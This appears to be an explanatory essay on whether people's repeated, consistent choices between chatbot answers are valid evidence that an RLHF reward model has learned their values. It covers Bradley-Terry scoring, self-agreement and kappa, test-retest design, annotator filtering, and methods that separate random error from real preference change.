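# Are Preferences That Stay Consistent Over Time and Mood Valid Evidence for a Learned Reward Model?

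## The inference from repeated choices to values

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives higher scores to the options it predicts a person will prefer. Companies that build chatbots train reward models on human choices, then use the scores to steer what the chatbot writes. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

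Suppose a reward model predicts a person's choices well, and those choices stay the same across different days and moods. Concluding that the model has captured what the person values still takes several steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

### From comparisons to scores

The inference starts from pairwise comparisons, in which a person chooses the better of two options. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The person picks Response A, which explains that molecules in the atmosphere scatter the shorter blue wavelengths more, over Response B, which mentions "the way light interacts with the atmosphere and stuff".

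Many interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Some use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and others use an eight-point scale without ties. But developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*. He also points out that the winner is only better than the alternative shown; both answers may be wrong, or both right.

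To turn wins and losses into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden strength p, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of the two strengths, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

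If the model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5, the gap is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. With a gap of zero, the model predicts that people will pick A 50% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%.

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. The scores come from a language model with one extra output layer, which produces a single number at the end of each response. Training adjusts this network until the average loss over all the recorded comparisons stops falling.

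Suppose the records for this pair favour A in 73 cases out of 100. For this pair alone, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, however the 73 came about. One person might have picked A on 73 days out of 100, or 73 people might pick A every time while 27 others always pick B. A standard reward model pools everyone's answers, so both cases affect it in the same way, even though only the first involves anyone wavering. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature", which seems about right.

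Developers use the finished scores in a few ways. The simplest is to generate several answers to a prompt and show the user the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the first one wins. Developers can also do this for many prompts and train the language model further on the winners. In reinforcement learning proper, they adjust the language model so as to maximise

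E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(new model ‖ original model),

that is, the average score of its answers y to prompts x, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. KL measures how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the price of drift. In all of these uses the score ranks texts that no person has ever compared, so a good deal depends on what the score is actually tracking.

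### Agreement with oneself, with others, and with a model

Researchers use the word "consistency" for at least three things, and only one of them is a person repeating a choice.

Self-agreement, or test-retest agreement, is the share of repeated questions that a person answers the same way as before. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal history. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response as before in 51 pairs (68.0%).

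People can repeat their own judgments fairly consistently while disagreeing with one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports on raters who judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a delay, with the order reversed, every new rating was within one point of the first. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between raters and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Judgments of ambiguous photographs show the same pattern less strongly. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators rescored 60 images each, and their new scores correlated at 0.788 with their own old ones, compared with 0.673 between annotators. Neither study asked about preferences,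 so the exact figures don't carry over.

Agreement among annotators is easily mistaken for stability over time. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) measures agreement among four annotators and interprets a high value as a sign that human preferences "are stable". But that measure does not show whether any of the four would answer the same way next week.

According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a basic assumption in annotation work is that data are reliable when several annotators agree on the labels. That makes sense when there is some standard for annotators to converge on. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that it stops making sense when annotators represent the range of preferences in a population, because they shouldn't be expected to agree. Agreement with others is also mostly irrelevant to what one particular person values, since someone with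 unusual values could disagree with everybody without ever contradicting themselves.

Agreement between a model and a person is usually measured by held-out accuracy, the share of choices outside the training data that the model predicts correctly. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reached 72.8% on people whose answers were not used in its training. That figure covers only pairs on which the person had called one answer "much better", so the relevant comparison is self-agreement on such pairs, which was 73.9%. The model is therefore roughly level with the people, though the 73.9% comes from only 46 repeated comparisons. Using the overall self-agreement of 68.0% instead would make the model look more accurate than the people.

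Some researchers divide the model's accuracy by the person's self-agreement. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains the practice for "digital twins", which are language models that receive one person's interview or survey answers and predict that person's answers to other questions. A score of 1.0 means the twin matches the person's answers as well as the person does when asked again two weeks later. Twins built from both interviews and surveys scored 0.86 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. A baseline given only each person's demographics scored 0.74, so a model can agree with someone quite often with very little information about them in particular.

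A larger dataset gives a similar ratio. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), people matched their own earlier answers with an average accuracy of 81.72%, a measure that gives credit for close answers to numerical questions as well as exact matches. The LLM twins reached 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the human figure, but *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. The twins model survey answers and are not reward models, but the ratio would mean the same thing for either. It shows how closely a model approaches the repeatable part of someone's answers, but not what that part consists of.

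### Four premises

The step from "this model predicts choices that the person repeats" to "this model has captured the person's values" needs four premises:

1. The person repeats their choices across sessions and moods.
2. What repeats reflects a preference that the person held before anyone asked the question.
3. That preference expresses the person's values, meaning what they care about in a way they would stand by.
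4. A model that predicts the choices has learned that preference.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about trouble at work on four separate days, and each time prefers a long, reassuring answer to a short, blunt one. Her choices are consistent, but they may not reflect her values. She may have no view on the matter and pick whichever answer looks more polished (survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes). Or she may have a settled taste for reassurance that, on reflection, she would rather not have. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, cites the economist Albert Hirschman's point that people have preferences about their own preferences. Even if she does value reassurance, a model trained on her choices may have learned only that longer answers win. Its predictions would be right as long as the reassuring answers were also the long ones.

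*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF data record preferences at all, sets out a similar chain. According to the paper, the standard procedure assumes that each person has a preference, that the annotation task validly captures it, and that pooling many people's answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. The paper concentrates on the first two assumptions and argues that they hold to different degrees for different tasks. The pooling assumption isn't needed when only one person's choices are at stake. The chain leaves the step from a preference to a value implicit.

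How much that step matters depends on what the model is for. A model can predict which film someone will pick tonight without identifying why they pick it. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the much larger aim of learning from behaviour a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that captures "what humans care about", so that a machine pursuing it could make the world better for people than they could themselves. A system that only imitates people will at best match them. If a system is meant to do better, it matters a great deal which of people's repeated choices were mistakes, because a machine whose utility function included those mistakes would pursue them more capably too.

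### Reliability, validity and evidence

Psychologists and survey researchers describe part of the problem by distinguishing reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result under the same conditions, and validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is reliable because repeated weighings give the same number, but it is not a valid measure of weight, and more weighings won't correct the error.

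Self-agreement measures reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant something else. This annotator may give the same answers every time and express a real preference, but the preference is about a different quality from the one the designers wanted to measure. Checking whether the answers repeat cannot reveal this mismatch.

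The comparison with a scale slightly understates the problem, though. The scale's error is the same for everyone, so it still ranks people correctly by weight, just as adding a constant to every score doesn't change the preference probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. The harmful errors in a reward model are those that favour some options over others, such as extra credit for length, because they can consistently reverse the ranking.

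Repeated choices can still be evidence of a value. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when its rivals are. So whether repeated choices are evidence of a value depends on which rival explanation we compare that hypothesis with.

Repeated choices are strong evidence against random answering. Someone who flips a coin on each two-way question has an even chance of repeating any one answer, and about one chance in a thousand of repeating all of ten. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their answers on 51 of 75 pairs, which is far from perfect, but coin-flippers would do that well less than twice in a thousand attempts. Participants also repeated themselves more often when they had called one answer "much better" (34 of 46 pairs) than when they had called it "slightly better" (17 of 29). This fits the idea that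 stronger preferences lead to steadier choices, although with so few pairs the gap could easily be luck.

A more general argument comes from the study of attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues, drawing on the survey researcher Jon Krosnick, say that a genuine preference tends to stay the same over time, survive a change of wording, predict what the person does and fit with the person's related attitudes. They also think that many ordinary comparisons, where one answer is plainly better than the other, are likely to draw on stable preferences. Lambert is more pessimistic and holds that preferences drift and depend on context and framing. But if he is right about preferences in general, a choice that stays the same across contexts is more notable.

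Repetition across moods strengthens the case further because it deliberately changes the conditions. If the woman with trouble at work picks the reassuring answer both when she is cheerful and when she is miserable, her choice did not depend on being miserable. The same goes for hunger, the time of day and anything else that differed between the sessions. But this reasoning can rule out only causes that changed. The wording of the question, the two answers, the screen layout and her reading habits all stayed the same. A habit of picking the longer answer would persist through every change of mood. It would make repeated choices about as likely as a value would, so even a hundred identical choices would be very weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

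## Measuring whether a person repeats their choices

The first of the four premises, that the person repeats their choices, is the easiest to check, because a researcher can ask the same questions again and compare the answers. The result still depends a good deal on how the researcher counts agreement and runs the second session.

### Raw agreement and chance

Raw self-agreement is the share of repeated questions that a person answers the same way. It is easy to understand, but people can score well on it without paying much attention to what they are comparing.

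Suppose a man compares 100 pairs of chatbot answers, then compares the same pairs again two weeks later. He picks the longer answer in 80 pairs each time, and his two choices match in 74:

| | Longer answer, second session | Shorter answer, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer, first session | 67 | 13 |
| Shorter answer, first session | 13 | 7 |

Now imagine someone who picks the longer answer 80% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. They would pick the longer answer twice in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and the shorter one twice in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would match themselves 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement rises above this chance level, as a share of the most it could rise:

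kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. So apart from his tendency to pick longer answers, the man's choices in the two sessions have little in common. Of the 20 pairs where he first picked the shorter answer, he picked it again in only 7.

Chance agreement grows as the answers become more lopsided. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who choose between labels A and B, and who each choose A 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

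Kappa also depends on how the researcher labels the options. If the researcher had arbitrarily labelled the answers A and B, the man would have picked each letter about half the time. Chance agreement would then be 50%, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. Both figures are correct. The 0.48 measures how well he repeats his choices for any reason, including length, while the 0.19 measures how well he repeats them beyond his lean towards length. The lower figure is more useful to someone who worries that a reward model has learned only to favour length. But it doesn't show that the man is erratic, since he leaned towards length equally strongly in both sessions.

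Real data show a similar drop from raw agreement to kappa. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to label 50 short texts for each of four language tasks, such as deciding whether a text is offensive, and to label them again two weeks later. The workers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time on average, but the average kappa was 0.23. The two measures also rank the tasks differently. Self-agreement was highest, at 80.5%, for deciding whether an expression refers to anything, yet kappa for that task was 0.22. For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, self-agreement was 72.6% and kappa was 0.28. Part of the reason may be that the first task has two possible labels and the second has three, so chance matches are less likely in the second.

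### Ratings on a scale

Many datasets contain ratings from 1 to 100 instead of choices between two options. People can't be expected to repeat a rating exactly, so researchers either allow some tolerance, such as 15 points, or calculate a correlation between the first and second ratings.

The correlation between a person's first and second ratings is high when the answers they rated higher the first time are also the ones they rated higher the second time. A shift that affects every rating equally doesn't change it, so if someone scores every answer 20 points lower on a bad day, the correlation can still be 1. This shift is harmless if the developer only compares answers rated on the same day, because the gaps between them stay the same, but it distorts comparisons between an answer rated on a good day and one rated on a bad day.

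The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can take such shifts into account. For one person rating the same items in several sessions, it is

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between sessions + remaining variance).

A day on which everything gets 20 points less adds to the variance between sessions and so lowers the ICC.

One has to check whether a reported ICC describes a single rating or an average. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people rate chatbot responses and calculated the ICC across raters. For text, it was 0.24 for one rater and 0.74 for the average of about nine. The standard formula for an average of k ratings, k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), predicts this increase, and would predict the same increase if one person gave nine ratings on nine days. Averaging makes the result much more reliable without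 making any single rating less noisy.

Low self-agreement on a rating scale isn't always noise. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored how subjective a set of texts was, then rescored 250 of them. Each person's new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, but more strongly with the other person's new scores, at 0.678. Carelessness is unlikely to make two people's scores converge, so both had probably moved towards a common reading of the task.

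### Changing one condition at a time

Ghafouri and colleagues define four measures of consistency. Three of them share one formula. For a person a who answers each of N items x under two conditions, c1 and c2,

consistency(a) = (1/N) × the sum over x of 1[r(x, c1) = r(x, c2)],

where r is the person's response and 1[...] equals 1 if the two responses match and 0 otherwise. What differs is the condition that changes:

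- Temporal consistency compares the same item, in the same wording, at two times.
- Framing consistency compares two wordings of the same question.
- Order consistency compares the same pair of responses shown in opposite orders.

For ratings, they replace the exact match with a difference of at most some threshold, such as 15 points on a 100-point scale.

It's useful to distinguish temporal consistency from order consistency. If a person always picks the response on the left, their temporal consistency is 100% when the layout stays the same. If the researcher swaps the sides, they pick the other response every time, so their order consistency is 0%.

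The fourth measure, cross-item consistency, is the correlation between a person's responses to different items meant to reflect the same value. For example, someone who cares about privacy should object to several kinds of intrusion. Low cross-item consistency suggests that a person has no coherent position, even if they answer each item the same way every time. This makes it the measure most closely tied to values, though it depends on the researcher grouping the items correctly.

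Ghafouri and colleagues take low temporal consistency as a sign of non-attitudes, low framing consistency as a sign that people construct the preference while answering, and low order consistency as a sign of answering with little effort. They add that people with a temporal consistency near 0.5, the chance level for two options, are probably producing non-attitudes. The worked example above shows that this benchmark can be too low, because someone who chooses the longer answer 80% of the time and has no view on the content would score 0.68, well above 0.5.

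### Designing the second session

People may remember their earlier answers if the second session comes too soon, and may have changed their minds if it comes much later. *Consistency is Key* reviews earlier studies, with gaps ranging from a few minutes to a year. Two of these studies tested the effect of the gap. In one, people matched words in a text with words in its translation, and their self-agreement fell steadily over gaps of one week, two weeks and a month. In the other, self-agreement fell similarly over gaps of minutes to days. Memory therefore probably inflates self-agreement measured within a single session, but we can't tell from the decline alone how much of it is due to forgetting and how much to people changing their minds.

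Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting repeats in a different session where possible, with at least 20 other items in between, and waiting one to two weeks for a thorough retest. They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeated items per person are enough to estimate that person's consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. If someone's true self-agreement is 75%, a test with 20 repeats can easily produce a score anywhere from 55% to 90%. That may be precise enough to identify a person who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary people by consistency.

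Researchers hide the earlier answers because a person who can see them may copy them or feel bound to defend them. Rating scales have a milder version of this problem. Broukhim and colleagues had participants move a slider that showed no number, to prevent anchoring. This presumably also made earlier ratings harder to remember.

Shuffling the sides keeps a habit of choosing one side from being mistaken for a preference. When Broukhim and colleagues showed two responses one after the other, raters scored the second one higher, whereas earlier work they cite found an advantage for the first. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the set-up, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a known amount. After shuffling, the researcher also has to record which response the person chose, since the side no longer identifies it. Broukhim and colleagues found that agreement calculated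 from the raw position labels was close to zero, because two raters who liked the same response would give it opposite labels whenever they saw the pair in opposite orders.

How often a person repeats their choices can depend as much on the mix of easy and hard pairs as on the person. Suppose someone's underlying scores never change and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a fresh draw each time. With a score gap of 3, this person picks the better answer about 95% of the time and matches their own earlier choice about 91% of the time. With a gap of 1, those rates fall to 73% and 61%. Almost anyone will therefore look consistent on a test of easy pairs and fickle on a test of close calls, so it is best to include both and report them separately. The 74.2% self-agreement in *Consistency is Key* comes from texts that the researchers picked because the original annotators had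 disagreed about them, so the rate on ordinary texts would probably be higher.

A person's consistency can also depend on what they are judging about the same material. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption", then repeated the task twice, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. Agreement between rounds, measured by kappa, was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference, and the time between rounds was the same for both. In two of the myths, many of the mismatches came from starting the same label one step earlier or later, which kappa treats like any other disagreement. This is one reader on an unusual task, but it is a good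 reason not to call a person consistent or inconsistent in general.

Some pairs are so close that the person has no preference. If they have to pick a winner anyway, they may pick differently next time and look inconsistent when they were indifferent. Allowing ties helps with this. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, people who declared a tie had rated the two responses only 3 to 4 points apart on average, compared with 42 points for text and 28 for audio when they declared a winner, so people seem to use the option roughly as intended. However, someone who answers "tie" every time will also look perfectly consistent. Kappa is undefined in this case, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

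Finally, repeat measurements leave out people who drop out. Of the 30 workers who began the first round in *Consistency is Key*, only 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks, and the 74.2% agreement rate applies only to those 16. If the other 14 were less conscientious and would have matched their own choices only half the time, the rate for all 30 would be about 63%. Attention checks also select people. Broukhim and colleagues excluded 12 of their 106 participants for preferring a nonsensical response to a coherent one. This is sensible, but any agreement rate then applies only to people who pass such checks, and a reward model may also be trained on choices from people who would not.

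### How seldom researchers check

Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers in September 2022. Out of more than 80,000 papers, they found 56 that reported self-agreement, or less than 0.07%. As they acknowledge, this percentage somewhat overstates the neglect, because many papers in the archive had no use for the measure. Still, 56 is very few for a field that relies so heavily on human labels. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough information to work out the time between the two rounds of labelling, and most of the rest repeated the items within a single session.

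Haldar and Hockenmaier write that, for generated text, data on whether people repeat their own ratings is "completely missing from human annotations in existing benchmarks". Ghafouri and colleagues say that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the more widely used RLHF datasets. Researchers usually report agreement between different people instead. Broukhim and colleagues cite agreement of 73–77% for comparisons of summaries and 63% for comparisons of helpful and harmless chatbot responses.

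Cost is a fairly weak excuse for not checking whether annotators repeat their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 annotations adds 500 annotations, or $250 to a budget of $5,000.

### Near-repeats in two preference datasets

Proper retests are rare, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for unplanned ones, where the same person had rated two similar prompts. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, with people's ratings of the responses. PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a request to a chatbot would be. The researchers compared prompts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning, and required a similarity of at least 0.90 for PRISM and 0.70 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's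 two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (35.7%). Many of the pairs aren't true repeats, so these figures don't measure how often people contradicted themselves.

Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, and in only 44 did those responses come from the same model. In about half of the pairs, then, the person gave different scores to different responses, as a rating task asks them to do. The 44 exact repeats, which Ghafouri and colleagues sort by likely cause, are real contradictions. But they include only cases where the scores differed, so we can't calculate a rate of self-agreement without also knowing how many exact repeats people scored alike.

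The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. When the researchers used a wider pool with the same similarity cut-off, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent. The rate was just as high for pairs with a similarity of 1.00. The wider pool, too, may contain many different responses to the same prompt. That would explain the rate more simply than if every pair were a true repeat and people contradicted themselves more often than not.

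PluriHarms has a different problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, one prompt should get a higher score. For example, both prompts in one pair ask how to win children's trust online, but one targets children under 12 and the other targets teenagers aged 14 to 16. In their appendix, the researchers count a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as consistent for these four pairs. By their percentages, there were about 106 such gaps. All of these gaps also meet the definition of inconsistency used to get the figure of 240, so more than two fifths of that figure consists of answers that the paper elsewhere treats as consistent.

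In the three equivalent pairs, the most informative part of the data, people's scores differed by more than 15 points in about 29% of 281 observations and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. Differences above 30 points occurred in 5% of observations for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, but in 24.2% for two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. This is decent evidence that wording can change harm ratings a lot, but it concerns framing consistency, and three pairs are too few to show how common the problem is.

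The 15-point threshold is also somewhat questionable. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it partly because it is about one standard deviation of a person's score differences. If those differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation, however small the differences are. They give practitioners better advice, which is to measure how much attentive people vary on items with an obvious answer and set the threshold well above that.

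### What happens when developers filter by consistency

A developer who drops the least consistent people to remove noise may also change the average opinion. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts.

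They simulated small annotation projects by repeatedly drawing five people per prompt and taking a majority vote, counting any rating above 50 as "harmful". If the people who remain in the pool tend to give higher ratings, prompts near the middle of the scale can easily cross that threshold. In the appendix, they count 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half votes, which suggests that part of the effect comes from halving the pool, regardless of which half remains.

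The filter also measured consistency without retests. It divided the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the spread expected from random groups of that person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person rates everything within a theme similarly. This could reflect a settled view, but the prompts within a theme are not equally harmful. An annotator who carefully separates a mild request about self-harm from a dangerous one would have a larger spread and could be removed as "inconsistent". The 13-point difference may therefore depend less on how steady people's judgments are than on whether they condemn whole topics or judge case by case.

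Developers can't easily avoid the issue by choosing better annotators in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in this ratio. They could instead keep everyone and multiply each person's contribution to the training loss by a consistency score, but that would still give the stricter raters in this dataset more influence. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves the reward model. The answer would depend on what counts as an improvement, since a model trained and tested only on consistent people may well score higher just because those people are easier to predict.

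## Telling random error from a real change of preference

An annotator's self-agreement falls whether a different answer in the second session is a mistake or a real change of mind. Filtering out inconsistent annotators makes sense if their changed answers are mistakes. But if they changed their minds, the new answers are the better guide to what they want now.

### Why two sessions are not enough

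Suppose a woman compares the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers in two sessions and changes her choice on 18 of them. Her preferences may have stayed the same, but 10% of the time she picks the answer she likes less, through inattention or a misclick. Her choice then changes whenever she errs in only one session, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. Or she may have made no errors and changed her mind about 18 pairs. Many combinations of error and real change would fit the result equally well.

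If she made a mistake, a developer should use both sessions, because the errors partly cancel out. If she changed her mind, the developer should use only the second session, because the first is out of date.

Ratings on a scale have the same problem. The correlation between two sessions is reliability multiplied by stability, and both are unknown. Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that does not come from random error. Stability is the correlation between the person's underlying preferences at the two times. A correlation of 0.6 could mean a reliability of 0.6 and perfect stability, or perfect reliability and a stability of 0.6.

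Shortening the gap between sessions gives people less time to change their minds, but it also makes them more likely to repeat answers they remember. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* points out that the usual method of interviewing people twice typically assumes they do neither.

### Three sessions

A third session helps because changes of preference can accumulate over time, while random errors don't. If random error alone makes the ratings differ, the first and third sessions should match as well as the first and second, but if people's preferences are drifting, the first and third should match less well.

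Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, explain a method based on this idea, which David Heise published in 1969. It treats each rating as a true score plus random error. If r12 is the correlation between the ratings in sessions 1 and 2, and s12 is the stability of the true scores between them, then

r12 = reliability × s12

r23 = reliability × s23

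r13 = reliability × s12 × s23.

Random error shrinks a correlation by the square root of the reliability for each of the two ratings involved, and the two square roots multiply to give the reliability itself. That is why it appears once in every line. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13.

Suppose r12 and r23 are both 0.6 and r13 is 0.5. The reliability is then 0.36 / 0.5 = 0.72, and the stability between adjacent sessions is 0.6 / 0.72, or about 0.83. The ratings contain both random error and real changes of preference, since r13 would be 0.6 with random error alone and 0.36 with changes of preference alone. Treating the raw correlation of 0.6 as the reliability would underestimate how precisely the ratings record what the person preferred on the day.

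The result assumes that errors are unrelated to the true scores and to one another. A habit of favouring longer answers isn't random error, so the method counts it as part of the true score. A reliability of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that 72% of the variation reflects values. The result also assumes that reliability is the same in every session. If it varies, the formula gives the reliability of the middle session.

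The most demanding assumption is that preferences in the first session affect those in the third only through the second. Suppose a man likes reassuring answers when he is miserable and blunt ones when he is cheerful, and he is miserable in sessions 1 and 3 but cheerful in session 2. His preferences change and then change back, which raises r13. If r13 rises to 0.7 while the other correlations stay at 0.6, the formula gives a reliability of 0.51 and a stability of 1.17. No correlation can exceed 1, so the researcher can see that something is wrong. If r13 is 0.55, the results are 0.65 and 0.92, which look plausible even though the method has counted some of his real changes as error.

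Hout and Hastings suspect something like this happened with questions about employment. They applied the method to 265 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. People who had a job in 2006 and lost it in the recession may have been more likely to be working again by 2010 than people who had no job in 2006. The method also gave a few reliabilities above 1, including 10.0 for one item, which they left out of their results.

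The method can still be checked against facts that can't change, such as a person's month of birth. Their stability should be about 1, and for the fixed demographic and religious facts it was. Average reliability was 0.88 for facts, 0.69 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. So even with real change accounted for, answers about what people think contain much more random error than answers about their circumstances.

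Small samples make the method riskier. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that the method's estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low, which is when a researcher most needs to separate error from change. It also shows that minor violations of the assumption about the first and third sessions can bias the estimates badly.

### Asking twice within each session

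Psychologists have developed true-and-error models for choices between two options. Birnbaum (2013) traces them to a 1971 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. The researcher asks each question twice per session over several sessions, usually with other questions in between and sometimes with the options reversed. According to *Individual true and error model* (2020), the analysis assumes that true preferences stay constant within each block of questions but may vary between blocks. If each session is one block, contradictions within a session are random errors, while those between sessions can also be real changes of preference.

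To illustrate, suppose a person's two answers differ 10% of the time within a session and 18% of the time between sessions. Let c be the share of preferences that changed between sessions. Where the preference stayed the same, the answers still differ 10% of the time because of slips. Where it changed, they differ 90% of the time, because in the other 10% a slip hides the change. So

0.18 = 0.10 × (1 − c) + 0.90 × c,

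which gives c = 0.10. About 10% of the preferences changed, slightly more than the 8% one would get by subtracting one rate from the other.

Memory can distort this estimate. Suppose the person contradicted themselves 10% of the time within a session, but would have done so 14% of the time if they hadn't remembered some of their earlier answers. Using 14% reduces the estimated share of changed preferences to about 6%. Filler questions and shuffled layouts help, but they lengthen the session. *Individual true and error model* notes that experiments of this kind often need several sessions of an hour or more, particularly to analyse people individually.

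The researcher can also look at which answers change together. Birnbaum argues that when a person's true preferences change from one block to the next, their answers stop being statistically independent. If the woman in the earlier example no longer wants reassurance, she should switch on many of the pairs that offer it, while random errors should be scattered across all the topics. Eighteen changes that all involve reassurance would look much more like a change of mind than eighteen unrelated ones. A lapse of attention could produce a similar cluster if those pairs appeared next to each other, so the researcher should spread them out.

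There is some direct evidence that preferences drift. In *Testing Transitivity*, 21 of 22 participants reversed their choices more often when the sessions were further apart, and the correlation was statistically significant for 15 of the 22. A constant error rate can't explain this, although fading memory might explain part of it. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) describe a version of the true-and-error model in which preferences drift gradually. If preferences drift all the time, they presumably drift a little within a session too, which violates the method's main assumption that they stay fixed within a session. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan 2020* tested the analysis on simulated data, including cases where preferences changed within sessions, and found it robust to certain violations.

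### Repeated choices about who gets a kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a single available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependants, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The researchers invited people to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, and the average gap between sessions was about 45 hours. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

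Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled. In the two easiest comparisons, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two with the most trade-offs, four features favoured each patient.

For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues calculated

response stability = times the person chose their more frequent answer / times they saw the comparison.

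The score runs from 0.5 to 1. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

This range makes people look steadier than self-agreement would. Someone who picks the same patient in five showings out of six departs from their usual answer 17% of the time. But six showings form 15 pairs, and the answers differ in five of those pairs, or 33%. Guessing would also usually score above the minimum, because a person who flips a coin six times will usually get more of one side than the other. Their average stability would be about 0.66. The participants clearly did better than that, but their answers to the hardest comparisons were closer to guesswork than a figure of 20% suggests.

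People were less stable on comparisons that they found difficult. A comparison counted as more difficult the closer the person's scores for the two patients were, as estimated from their other choices. Stability was also lower for people who weighed more features and, to a lesser extent, for those who took longer to respond. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is related to how people deliberate and is not just random noise. The link with difficulty doesn't establish this, however, since random flips are also more common when the scores are close.

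Each comparison appeared twice in each session, so the design is well suited to a true-and-error analysis. But the stability score pools all the responses, so a person who changed their mind once between sessions can get the same score as a person who made several random errors.

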